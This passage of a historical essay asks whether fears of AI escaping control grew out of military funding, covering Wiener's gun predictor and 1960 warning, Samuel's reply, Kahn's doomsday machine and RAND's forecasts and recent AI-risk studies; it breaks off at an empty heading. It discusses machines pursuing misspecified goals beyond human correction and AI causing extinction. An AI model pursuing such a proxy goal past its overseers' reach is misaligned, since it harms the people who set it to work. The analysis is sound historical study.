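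4. During a flight, multiply the latest eleven positions by their weights and add them up to get a forecast for 20 seconds ahead.

Wiener also had to separate the plane's movements from the trackers' mistakes. He found a dip in the data at swings lasting about 13.5 seconds and attributed slower swings to the plane and faster ones to the trackers.

Wiener chose to minimise the square of the distance by which a shot missed because the mathematics was manageable, but he admitted that this was not what a gunner wanted, which was as many hits as possible. A miss of a mile is no more useless than a miss of 100 yards, but squaring the distances makes the longer miss count as about 310 times worse.

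### Flights 303 and 304

Bigelow built a laboratory version of the problem. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall while an operator tried to follow it with a second spot, using a control designed to give misleading sensations. The predictor forecast the result well. George Stibitz, a Bell Labs mathematician who supervised the project, recalled feeling that it had read his mind. Weaver wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle", as Mindell (1996) reports in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering.

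In the autumn of 1942 Wiener and Bigelow toured military sites and obtained records of two flights, numbered 303 and 304, from the army's anti-aircraft board at Camp Davis in North Carolina. Wiener compared his method with a much simpler one that he credited to Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs. Bode's method drew a straight line from an earlier position through the plane's present position and extended it. If the plane was 1,000 yards along its course 10 seconds ago and is 2,000 yards along it now, the method predicts that it will be at 4,000 yards in 20 seconds.

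Wiener took the weights for his first test from flight 303. On that flight his forecast was closer than the straight-line forecast 90 times out of 134, but it scored only 43 hits to the straight line's 41. He then used the same weights on flight 304. His method still had a slightly smaller average squared error, which was the measure he had chosen, but it scored fewer hits, which mattered more to a gunner: 48 to the straight line's 53.

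In January 1943 he reported a further test, in which he used statistics to correct Bode's method for sideways errors.

| Flight | Hits by a straight line from a fixed starting point | Hits by a straight line from ten seconds earlier | Hits with the statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | 6 | 22 | 23 |
| 304 | 35 | 55 | 49 |
| Both | 41 | 77 | 72 |

Wiener thought the main problem was that a plane had too many chances to change its flight pattern in 20 seconds. He expected his method to do better over shorter times. But he told Weaver that existing equipment was much closer to the best possible than he had expected, and that the committee should concentrate on making predictors simple and quick to produce. A proper study would need dozens or even hundreds of flights. He recommended such a study as part of the armed services' long-term programme, but not for the present war.

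The committee ended the project that month. According to Mindell, Wiener's two contracts had cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of the committee's spending on fire control. Mindell finds it odd that the committee dropped such cheap and original work. He suggests that Wiener's failure to fit in may have played a part, but he has no document that confirms it.

### Galison and the enemy pilot

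The historian of science Peter Galison argued in a 1994 article, "The Ontology of the Enemy", that cybernetics' picture of human beings came from this failed project. In a passage that Hypothesis reproduces, he writes that the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices is "indissolubly tied to their genealogy", and traces it to the wartime view of the pilot as a servomechanism.

In an interview published as *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), Galison explained that gunners could not see the enemy pilot or ask about his plans. They could observe only the plane's movement, and it made no difference to them whether a wobble came from the pilot, the machinery or the wind. Wiener therefore treated pilot and plane together as a "black box", a device that one describes by what goes in and what comes out, without knowing how it works inside. He analysed the gunner on his own side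 the same way, since the gunner also had delays and habits that affected the shot. He then extended the approach to purposeful behaviour of every kind.

Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published this extension in a 1943 paper. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed towards a goal. By this definition, a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship has a purpose. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition ruled out nothing, since a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would qualify. Wiener and Rosenblueth were willing to call a loaded roulette wheel purposeful, but they distinguished it from devices like the torpedo, which actively correct themselves. By then, in Galison's account, Wiener was claiming that humans did not differ from machines as objects of scientific study.

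The definition matters to Wiener's later warning because worrying that a machine has the wrong purpose requires accepting that a machine can have a purpose. Military work probably did contribute that idea.

But the wartime reports fit Galison's picture of the enemy less well. The pilot in Wiener's calculations was out of reach, as Galison says, but was not trying to outwit anyone. Wiener concluded in January 1943 that deliberate evasive flight at 10,000 feet or more was too irregular for prediction to be worth attempting. His final reports dealt mostly with planes flying nearly straight, which strayed off course because of bumpy air and small errors. His data came from flights at an American base. Galison also describes a machine that started afresh with each pilot and learned that pilot's habits, but in the first reported tests Wiener applied the weights from one recorded flight to another.

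Studying people from the outside was not new either. Behaviourist psychologists had been doing so for decades, and Galison presents Wiener as extending their approach. Galison also says that cybernetics could have arisen in some other way, and notes that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used it to understand society, not to kill people with torpedoes. He warns that anyone who borrows the theory may also borrow a military way of organising things. This is a weaker claim than saying that the theory cannot be separated from its military origins.

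### Feedback before the war

Much of cybernetics was older than Wiener's gun project. James Watt's steam engines had used feedback since 1788. As the engine sped up, two spinning balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine down. Mindell finds that four groups of American engineers developed the theory and practice of feedback between the world wars. Bell Labs wanted clearer long-distance telephone calls, and MIT's electrical engineers wanted stable power networks. The Sperry company made automatic pilots and military equipment, while the navy and its contractors worked on aiming guns. Wiener mentioned almost none of this work in his writings on cybernetics.

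Biologists had their own account of self-regulation. In *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932), the physiologist Walter Cannon described how the body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. Rosenblueth had worked with Cannon, and in May 1942 he discussed the work he was doing jointly with Wiener and Bigelow at a meeting sponsored by the Macy Foundation, a medical charity. The mathematics of the predictor also had a second origin. Wiener acknowledged that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar method somewhat earlier, which Wiener had not known about. Kolmogorov had approached it as a problem in pure mathematics.

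But part of Mindell's evidence supports the relocation argument. He shows that other engineers had described people as servomechanisms before Wiener did, but the clearest examples come from gun control. In May 1941 Harold Hazen of MIT visited the army's anti-aircraft research facilities and recommended studying "the human being as a servo". A year later an engineer at Bell Labs analysed a gunner's eye, brain and muscles as parts of a feedback loop. On Mindell's account, then, Wiener deserves less credit for the idea, but the military still deserves a good share.

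Mindell also thinks secrecy helps to explain the philosophical tone and biological examples of the 1943 paper, because Wiener was free to publish on animals and purpose but not on the details of aiming guns. If so, military secrecy made cybernetics look less military, and perhaps encouraged Wiener to state it as a general theory.

The clearest evidence that Wiener did not see the whole world in military terms is a distinction he drew in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He imagined two devils a person might have to fight and named them after the Manichaeans, who believed in an active evil power, and St Augustine, who saw evil as a lack of good. The Manichaean devil wants to win and will bluff or change tactics to do so. The Augustinian devil is only the disorder and ignorance that make the world hard to understand, and it does not change its methods to trick us. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*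 quotes Wiener asking which of the two the scientist is playing against, and his answer was the Augustinian devil.

Wiener had worked on a weapon but still refused to think of nature as an enemy commander. Galison can reply that this distinction concerns nature, and that Wiener continued to describe people as machines. That is true, but Wiener also held strong views about how people should be treated. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in a chapter that Schultz (1999) posted online, traces those views to liberal humanism, the belief that people are rational and have a right to run their own lives. She finds a constant tension in his work between this belief and cybernetics.

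### The refusal, and who paid afterwards

Wiener was not a pacifist during the war. Mindell reports that he proposed filling anti-aircraft shells with flammable gas and setting fire to forests and grain crops. In 1943 he also recommended that the armed services continue his line of research. His public opposition began after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published a letter, under the heading "A Scientist Rebels", in which Wiener refused to send a missile researcher his wartime report on prediction. He argued that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it, and he blamed "the tragic insolence of the military mind".

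Wiener later connected this change of heart with his warnings about machines. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he recalled deciding to give up secrecy and seek "the greatest publicity" for what the new technology might do, good or bad. He wrote this several years after the events, but it is consistent with what he did at the time. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he described trying to alert trade unions to automation and called his moral position "not very comfortable", in a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*.

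In 1949 Wiener wrote an essay for the *New York Times*, which did not print it. According to a John Markoff article reposted by Beyond THC, the essay warned that if factories adopted automatic machines and kept valuing people as they already did, the result would be an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". Wiener also compared machines that learn to a genie that will not willingly return to its bottle. These warnings were about employers and workers, so opposition to the military can be a better explanation for his decision to speak out than for everything he said.

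Wiener's main sponsors after the war were civilian. One was the Rockefeller Foundation, which supported his early work on cybernetics, including physiological research with Rosenblueth in Mexico. He owed this support partly to Weaver, a contact from his war work. Weaver had supervised the gun project and also ran the foundation's programme for the natural sciences, as *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* points out. Geoghegan (2012), in *The Cybernetic Apparatus*, finds that Rockefeller and MIT programmes also carried cybernetic ideas into linguistics and anthropology.

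The Macy Foundation paid for the conferences that made cybernetics known among scientists. Barbrook's claim that American intelligence secretly passed money through the foundation has some basis, but seems to concern a different programme. In *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979), the journalist John Marks reported that the CIA used the foundation for a year or two in the 1950s to disguise payments for LSD research. The cybernetics conferences ran from 1946 to 1953, and the CIA was founded in September 1947. Marks's account does not show that intelligence money paid for the conferences, and the payments he describes came too late to influence *Cybernetics*.

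The Research Laboratory of Electronics, which MIT opened in 1946, gives the relocation argument better support. The laboratory depended mainly on a joint contract with the armed services, and Wiener took a leading part in its seminars. Military money helped to pay for the people and ideas around him after he had refused to work on weapons. His own break with the military was also incomplete. According to Mindell, he did occasional consulting for it until the early 1950s, and his attitude softened.

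This support counts as opportunity. The Rockefeller and laboratory money may have given Wiener time and good colleagues, but he publicly criticised military projects while the armed services paid for much of his university's research. By the time of his best-known warning he was a professor of mathematics with a secure post, and the printed article lists no sponsor.

### The purpose put into the machine

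Wiener (1960) adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, from a lecture he had given to a committee on science and human welfare in Chicago the previous December. He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce nothing that people have not put into it. He wrote that this belief had led many to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of humanity.

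Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. As Wiener described it, such a program scores each possible move on features such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. It can also review earlier games and change the importance of each feature to match what had led to wins.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a piece is worth 10 points and each available move is worth 1. A capture that gains one piece but loses six available moves scores 10 − 6 = 4, while a quiet move that opens three moves scores 3, so the program captures. If its record then leads it to value each available move at 2, the capture scores 10 − 12 = −2 and the quiet move scores 6, so the program makes the quiet move, a choice its programmer did not plan. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, programs of this kind could beat the people who wrote them.

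Wiener then argued that machines may act so fast that people understand what they do only after they have finished, like a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall. In 1951 Turing had suggested turning off the power at strategic moments, but Wiener's argument shows why that might not be enough, since people must know when to use the switch. Wiener compared them to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand up because their bodies do not signal where their limbs are.

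Someone who can watch a machine and correct it can give it a rough instruction. But if the machine acts too fast to interrupt and its actions cannot be undone, the instruction has to be right from the start. Wiener concluded that we had better be quite sure the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's conclusion about purpose would apply even to a fairly stupid machine, provided it was fast enough and hard enough to stop. The machine would not have to be smarter than people or want power. Wiener also worried about machines becoming more intelligent, and compared them to an educated Greek slave who ends up controlling a less intelligent Roman master. He thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience could not go together.

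### War games, bottles and wishes

Wiener took his examples from several places, and they do different jobs in the argument.

| Example | Where it comes from | What it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Napoleon judging their opponents | Military history | A player can learn from an opponent's past behaviour |
| A machine trained on war games | Cold War planning | Winning by the rules of a game may destroy what the players value |
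| The checkers program | Computer research at IBM | A machine can outplay its programmer |
| A bottle factory set to maximum output | Industry | A machine can do harm by following a bad instruction |
| Ataxia | Medicine | Control requires information as well as power |
| The sorcerer's apprentice, the genie and the monkey's paw | Stories | Magic can grant the wrong wish, or free something dangerous |

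In his most alarming example, Wiener expected that learning machines might one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be dead before they had enough experience. Trainers would have to use war games, as armies did to train human officers. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

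Wiener makes the same point without weapons in his example of a bottle factory. The factory is told to produce as much as possible. It fills up with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before realising that production should have stopped six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener used the war game to show how much might be at stake, but he could have removed it and kept his conclusion, since these other examples already show how a literal instruction can lead to disaster.

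Military work may have influenced Wiener's warning in a less obvious way. In 1942 he had designed a method to minimise squared error, knowing that gunners wanted hits, and on flight 304 he had seen it do better on squared error and worse on hits. Eighteen years later he was warning about machines that score well by a measure that differs from what people want. He had also spent two years working on a weapon whose shells nobody could steer after firing. Both features of the gun problem reappear in the warning, and it is reasonable to think that the experience made him more alert to them.

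This is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence that Good reused a codebreaking method. Wiener does not mention the predictor in the 1960 article, and the two texts share no formula. Jacobs wrote about a wish that goes wrong before Wiener was ten. Wiener probably gained a technical understanding of feedback and delay from the gun project, and perhaps learned to choose the right measure, but the idea of getting exactly what one asked for was already old in folklore.

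The dangerous machine's purpose differs from its owners' real wishes because they failed to express those wishes properly, and it acts before they can correct the mistake. It is not trying to deceive anyone, so it isn't modelled on an enemy pilot either. In Wiener's terms, the danger is much more Augustinian than Manichaean. The one example that fits this badly is the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, which has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees it.

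A critic could still see some of the military outlook in the war-game passage, since Wiener measures the disaster partly by what "we" wish for "our country" and does not call there for nuclear disarmament. But he points out that a strategist's own measure of success might lead to the destruction of the country it was supposed to protect, so it is hard to read the passage as written on the strategists' behalf.

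### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, to believe otherwise was to believe in magic or to deny that people have free will.

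Samuel understood the checkers program better than Wiener, and he was right that it had not rebelled. It changed the weight it gave to various features by following his instructions. His reply is a good answer to the story of the genie that has sworn to kill, and to any suggestion that a machine must develop wishes of its own.

But it does not refute Wiener's main argument. If a machine does only what its instructions imply, a mistake in the instructions becomes more important. A machine that obeys perfectly ruins the owner of the bottle factory. Samuel's phrase about intentions that follow from the programmer's also covers the dangerous case, because a programmer may not foresee everything that follows. Samuel wrote the rules by which his program learned, yet it could still beat him.

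Samuel kept to his position. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper by Wiener as level-headed because Wiener saw no great harm in computers, and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article. This suggests that Wiener's alarm varied from one paper to another, although in his 1949 essay he was already very pessimistic about machines that learn.

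Samuel worked for a company that was telling the public not to fear its computers. That doesn't make his reply wrong, any more than Wiener's gun project makes his warning wrong, and both men gave reasons that readers could check. But of the two, only Samuel was speaking for a patron's interests. The program they were arguing about also had military connections, since Samuel had developed an early version on IBM's 701, first sold as the Defense Calculator. The military market had helped make possible both Wiener's evidence and the computer business that IBM was reassuring the public about.

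### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book published in 1964, the year he died. In its opening pages he connected power with control, and judging human purposes with ethics and religion. He used Samuel's program to discuss an old religious puzzle, whether a creator can play a real game against its own creation, as God seems to do with the devil in the Book of Job. Wiener thought the answer was yes, at least for human creators, because Samuel's program could beat Samuel.

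The title refers to the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life, and Wiener again uses the story of the monkey's paw. He repeated that a machine that pursues goals will not necessarily pursue ours unless we design it to. He also rejected the hope that machines would do our thinking for us. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he says that the future will not be a comfortable hammock with robot slaves waiting on us, and that using machines will require more honesty and intelligence from us.

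In the book, Wiener also thought that some admirers of machines might hand over decisions they ought to make themselves because they wanted to escape responsibility. They could blame a disaster on a device that nobody fully understood but everybody took to be objective, just as a soldier in a firing squad can hope that his own rifle holds the blank cartridge. Wiener expected the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war, on either side, to ease his conscience this way, and he thought that war would be the last. The military is a target of this warning, and Wiener blames the officials who hand over the decision rather than the machine.

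## RAND: nuclear strategy, forecasting and machine danger

While Wiener was warning that officials might let a machine decide whether to wage nuclear war, analysts at RAND were studying how such a war could start. The US Army Air Forces started RAND in 1946 as a project at the Douglas Aircraft Company. Two years later it became an independent non-profit corporation, with the Air Force as its main customer. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) covers its history during a period when both superpowers spent vast sums on national security.

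The relocation argument names RAND alongside Bletchley Park and MIT, but none of the three men seems to have worked at RAND. Turing stayed in Britain, Good's American defence post was at IDA, and Wiener publicly refused to help with missiles while RAND was still part of an aircraft company. Von Neumann did advise RAND, but he gave no prominent warning about machines escaping control. RAND therefore can't have influenced the three men's warnings by paying them, but it could still have supplied ideas to them or to people who took up the subject later.

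### Locks on bombs and a doomsday machine

In October 1958 the sociologist Fred Iklé completed a RAND memorandum on how a nuclear weapon might go off without anyone in authority wanting it to. He worked on it with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky. According to a summary of the memorandum, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), he proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that would stop a warhead from exploding unless they detected signs of authorised use.

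Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* reposts a recollection in which Iklé wrote that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks before 1957, and that a single airman could have set one off. The date looks too early, since Iklé was still asking for locks in 1958. He worried about a weapon in the hands of a careless, disturbed or disloyal person, and the machines in his memorandum, locks and sensors, were safeguards against such people.

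In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, described a danger from an automatic procedure. He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. Its builders would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from sensors all over the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device. This would deter any sane enemy, because no attacker could hope to survive.

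Kahn invented this doomsday machine in order to reject it, and so show that frightening the enemy could not be the only aim of a defence policy. The machine was terrifying, certain to respond and fairly cheap, but nobody could control it. If it failed, it would kill everyone, and no human would have a chance to intervene. Kahn reported that almost everyone he told about it found it unacceptable, except some scientists and engineers who had concentrated on making deterrence as effective as possible.

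This is close to Wiener's war-game machine, which wins by the rules but loses the country in the process. In both cases people give a machine a single goal that leaves out most of what they care about, and they have no way of stopping it. But there is no sign that Wiener took the idea from Kahn, and he gave the lecture behind his article before Kahn's book came out. Wiener's machine also learns from experience, while Kahn's only counts explosions and isn't intelligent.

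Warnings about accidental war could also serve the Air Force's interests. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling, a former member of RAND's senior staff, discussed false alarms and mischief as causes of war in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. The version printed in *Air Force Magazine* ends with a call for forces that could survive an attack. The reasoning is sound, since a commander whose missiles can survive a first strike has less reason to launch them on a doubtful radar signal, but it also supports buying more weapons. The article recommended nothing about intelligent machines.

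Film-makers did more than RAND to link nuclear strategy with the danger of intelligent machines. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* groups the doomsday machine of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) with the intelligent computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *Colossus* (1970). Stanley Kubrick made the first two films and took the doomsday machine from Kahn. People who remember these films may well think of nuclear strategy and rebellious computers as a single fear, but the films came too late to have prompted the early warnings.

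### Paul Armer's defence of intelligent machines

The RAND paper with the most promising title is "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", by Paul Armer, who ran the corporation's computing department. A bibliography that Ptak (2011) reproduces dates it to September 1960 and lists a version in the magazine *Datamation* in March 1963. Armer wrote to improve the climate for research on artificial intelligence. He thought that intelligence comes in many kinds and degrees, so it was pointless to argue about whether machines could think and more useful to ask how far they could go in each kind.

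Like Turing, Armer thought fear of intelligent machines was one reason people dismissed the research. But Armer wanted to reassure people, which made him closer to Samuel at IBM than to Turing, who offered no comfort.

Armer also pointed to the Soviet Union, where he believed researchers were taking the subject seriously. He had visited Soviet computing centres in 1959 with an American delegation. Two other accounts suggest that he was broadly right. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum concluded after talks with Soviet researchers that their work was only slightly behind the West's and would advance quickly if they got more time on computers. In 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet officials considered decision-making machines essential to running their economy and were giving the research substantial support.

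One would expect a defence institute to add the Soviet comparison, since an Air Force reader with no interest in the nature of thought would still care whether the Russians were ahead. The military setting may well have affected this part of Armer's argument. If so, it gave him a reason to want the machines sooner, as we would expect from Barbrook's account.

### What the 1964 panel expected

RAND's closest approach to the question Turing and Good had raised was a survey about the next fifty years. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, questioned six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, preventing war, and future weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 replied. Of these, 35 worked for RAND and seven were RAND consultants. The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part.

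Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to collect expert opinion without holding a meeting. In a meeting, people may defer to the most senior person, follow the majority, or refuse to back down from something they have said in public. In a Delphi survey they answer separately by questionnaire, and nobody knows who gave which answer. This one had four rounds, about two months apart:

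1. The participants suggested developments that might happen.
2. They divided the probability of each development among several periods. If someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance of it happening by 1979 and a further 30 per cent chance in the 1980s, the organisers recorded 1989 as that person's "50 per cent year". They then found the median, the year with half the answers on either side.
3. The organisers told everyone where the group agreed, and asked those who disagreed to explain why.
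4. They passed on the minority's reasons, and everyone could revise their estimates.

One suggestion was that computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The automation panel's answers varied widely, and the organisers suspected that its members had understood the question differently. They replaced it with one about intelligence tests, which they then made more precise.

| Round | Question | Median date | Date from which the latest quarter of answers began |
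|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | When will computers be the most significant intelligence on earth? | About 2030 | Never |
| 3 | When will a machine understand standard IQ tests and score above 150? | 1995 | 2025 |
| 4 | The same, where "understand" means being able to answer printed questions in English | 1990 | 2000 |

Much of the narrowing may have come from asking an easier question rather than from the method. A machine can do well on a printed test without being the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer wanted a clear answer, and in rewording the question they removed the part that would have interested Turing. Nothing suggests that they did so to please the Air Force, since they reworded other vague questions too. The science panel also considered the original idea and agreed that it would not happen for decades, if ever.

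The final date of 1990 was about three decades too early. The organisers dropped the original question, but its date of about 2030 now looks much more reasonable. Only 14 or 15 people on each panel answered each round on average, so a good guess may have been luck. The same automation panel expected a direct link between brain and computer to extend human intelligence by 2010, and the science panel expected one by 2020, though both panels were deeply divided.

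Gordon and Helmer listed the test-passing machine among the features of the world in 2000, along with ocean farming and general immunisation, and didn't treat it as a threat. They also searched the panels' forecasts thoroughly for possible weapons. They included secretly putting contraceptives in an enemy's water supply and using specially bred animals for reconnaissance, but suggested no military use for a machine with an IQ above 150.

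They ended with four warnings, about war, the unequal distribution of resources, automation, and eugenics. On automation, they feared that only the ablest people would be needed to run the economy and that a majority might become "economically useless". A third of the automation panel expected social upheaval. This resembles what Wiener told the trade unions, but it is a danger from machines that work as intended. The relevant panel thought that if a major war came, there was an 11 per cent chance that it would start inadvertently and a 7 per cent chance that it would start with a surprise attack out of the blue. Most of the remaining probability went to crises and small wars that escalated.

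Of the four documents, Iklé's deals with a weapon and Kahn's with an automatic procedure. Armer, Gordon and Helmer wrote about intelligent machines, but none of them warned that the machines would escape control. RAND staff could have read such warnings elsewhere by 1960, and Asimov and Clarke had both written stories about machines with minds of their own. If working for the Air Force tended to make people afraid of intelligent machines, that fear should appear in these papers.

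### The methods RAND passed on

RAND's influence on later thinking about AI is easier to find in its methods. One of them, the Delphi method, has a military history. In an early application, RAND asked experts to imagine themselves as Soviet planners, choose American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions production by a given amount. The Air Force was still paying for experiments with the method when Dalkey (1969) published *The Delphi Method*. But Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, had already recommended it to public and private planners as a replacement for "haphazard intuitive gambles". Governments and companies have since used it for many purposes unrelated to bombing.

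The method can produce agreement without accuracy, and people may move towards the median because they are tired of disagreeing. Gordon and Helmer found that the spread of opinion usually shrank to about five-eighths of its original size when they repeated a question, and that it was wider for events further in the future. If the median date was 36 years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from 24 to 60 years away, a range that is lost when someone quotes only the median.

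A forecast can also change what happens, so a successful warning may later look like a false alarm. Gordon and Helmer looked for a forecast that would still be right after everybody had heard it. In an invented example, a disaster has a 30 per cent chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast frighten people into reducing that chance by 5 points. A forecast of 30 per cent would bring the chance down to 15 per cent and so be wrong, while a forecast of 20 per cent would bring it down to 20 per cent and be right.

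The second method, the scenario, owes much to Kahn, who borrowed the word from the film industry. A scenario is an imagined sequence of events that shows how one could lead to the next and where someone could have acted differently. The writer starts with a situation, adds a trigger such as a false radar signal, and works out how each side would respond with the information it had. The writer can then rerun the scenario, changing one decision at a time, to see which decisions matter most.

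Scenarios are good for revealing steps that planners have overlooked, but they can easily mislead people about probability. Every added detail makes a story more vivid and less likely to come true exactly as told. If a path to disaster has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole path is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. There may also be many other paths, so we can't infer the probability of disaster from the probability of one story.

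The third method uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. When Iklé and Madansky were writing, no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, but nobody could safely assume from this that the risk was zero. If every handling of a weapon carries the same unknown chance of an explosion, and we start by considering every value of that chance equally likely, then after n safe handlings the probability of at least one explosion in the next m is m / (n + m + 1). After 10,000 safe handlings, the probability of at least one explosion in the next 10,000 is therefore about 50 per cent.

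That figure is far too high for a real weapon, because engineers know enough about bombs not to assume at the start that a very dangerous design is as likely as a safe one. But it shows that a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the number of weapons is growing.

Analysts can also divide the catastrophe into steps and study each one. If one person in 1,000 would misuse a weapon and its lock fails once in 1,000 attempts, the risk from each person is one in a million, provided the two are independent. The calculation would be wrong if that person were a technician who knew how to open the lock, and analysts often disagree about such connections.

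*Accidental War*, by the political writers Goldstein and Miller, argued in the early 1960s that there were no experts on accidental war, only people who read newspapers and RAND reports "with more or less vivid imaginations". The objection was fair, because an expert on bombs has no experience of a war that began by mistake. But Goldstein and Miller also mentioned some 50 known weapons failures that had not caused a nuclear explosion, and these were real evidence about some of the steps that could lead to such a war.

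People can use all three methods without sharing RAND's beliefs. Kahn wrote scenarios to argue that a country could survive a nuclear war and recover, and peace campaigners wrote them to argue the opposite. Someone who writes a scenario to show how an AI system might escape control is using a method from Cold War planning. To show that the belief that AI might escape control also came from RAND, a critic would first need to find it there, and it does not appear in these four documents.

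A better criticism is that a field that relies on surveys of insiders and on stories about the end of humanity may come to trust a small circle of similar people. Just over half of the people who answered Gordon and Helmer's survey had ties to RAND, and Gordon and Helmer treated the respondents' judgement as a guide to the world's future. Such trust would be a good reason to ask a wider range of people, but it would not show that the small circle was wrong.

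### Who pays for RAND's work on AI

In this century RAND has become a prominent centre of research on AI risk. Its 2024 study "The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks" had teams plan imaginary attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Another RAND report that year set out how AI companies could stop spies and criminals from stealing their models. In "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2025), RAND researchers again used scenarios, this time to consider whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that this would be extremely difficult but that they could not rule it out.

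The US government remains RAND's main client, but a good deal of money for its AI work has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their connection with RAND predates the AI funding and includes a $103,000 grant for a report on legalising marijuana, listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*.

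The later gifts were much larger. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023), then $2.5 million for training and research on technology policy (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*, 2024). Another $6 million went to a RAND centre on technology and security (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*). These three gifts total $19 million, and there were others. Open Philanthropy listed all three under risks from advanced AI. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and, according to Longterm Wiki, has given away more than $4 billion since 2014.

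Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend each gift. Matheny had previously run a research agency for American intelligence and worked in the White House, and Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his earlier work on technology and security. The funder could influence RAND's work by finding a leader who already considered the subject important and giving him money to hire people, without telling RAND what to conclude.

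The grants became controversial in late 2023. Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. It also reported that some RAND employees were uneasy about its links with Effective Altruism, a movement closely tied to Open Philanthropy. Critics complained that a technology billionaire's money was steering government policy towards distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. RAND defended its role as ordinary policy advice.

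The critics had good reason to want the funding known, since government officials may give more weight to advice from RAND than to the same advice from a campaign group. But the grants don't show that the funders bought RAND's findings. The study of biological attacks reported no significant danger from the chatbots it tested, and the extinction study was not alarmist. The source of the money did not determine the results, just as it had not in the military-funded interviews of Soviet refugees. It probably had more effect on which questions RAND had the staff to study.

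In the relocation argument, defence institutions pass their outlook on to people who worry about AI. In RAND's case, a funder that already worried about AI paid a defence institution to study it. This doesn't show what influenced Turing in 1951, but it makes RAND's present interest in AI risk poor evidence that the worry began there. RAND's critics mostly object to money from a Facebook fortune, so their complaint is again about Silicon Valley.

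## Military-funded researchers who gave no warning, and writers who warned without military money

Paul Armer worked at RAND with Air Force funding and wrote to calm people's fears of intelligent machines. One such case proves little, but looking only at Turing, Good and Wiener leaves out researchers like him. All three gave warnings, so their careers can't show whether people with military funding were any more likely to warn than people without it.

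Suppose that 200 people write about computers and the military pays 160 of them. If one in twenty people in each group gives a warning, eight warnings come from the funded group and two from the rest. A historian who reads only the warnings will find military money behind 80 per cent of them and may conclude that the money produced them, even though both groups were equally likely to warn. To avoid this mistake, the historian would also have to count the people who gave no warning.

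### Four kinds of case

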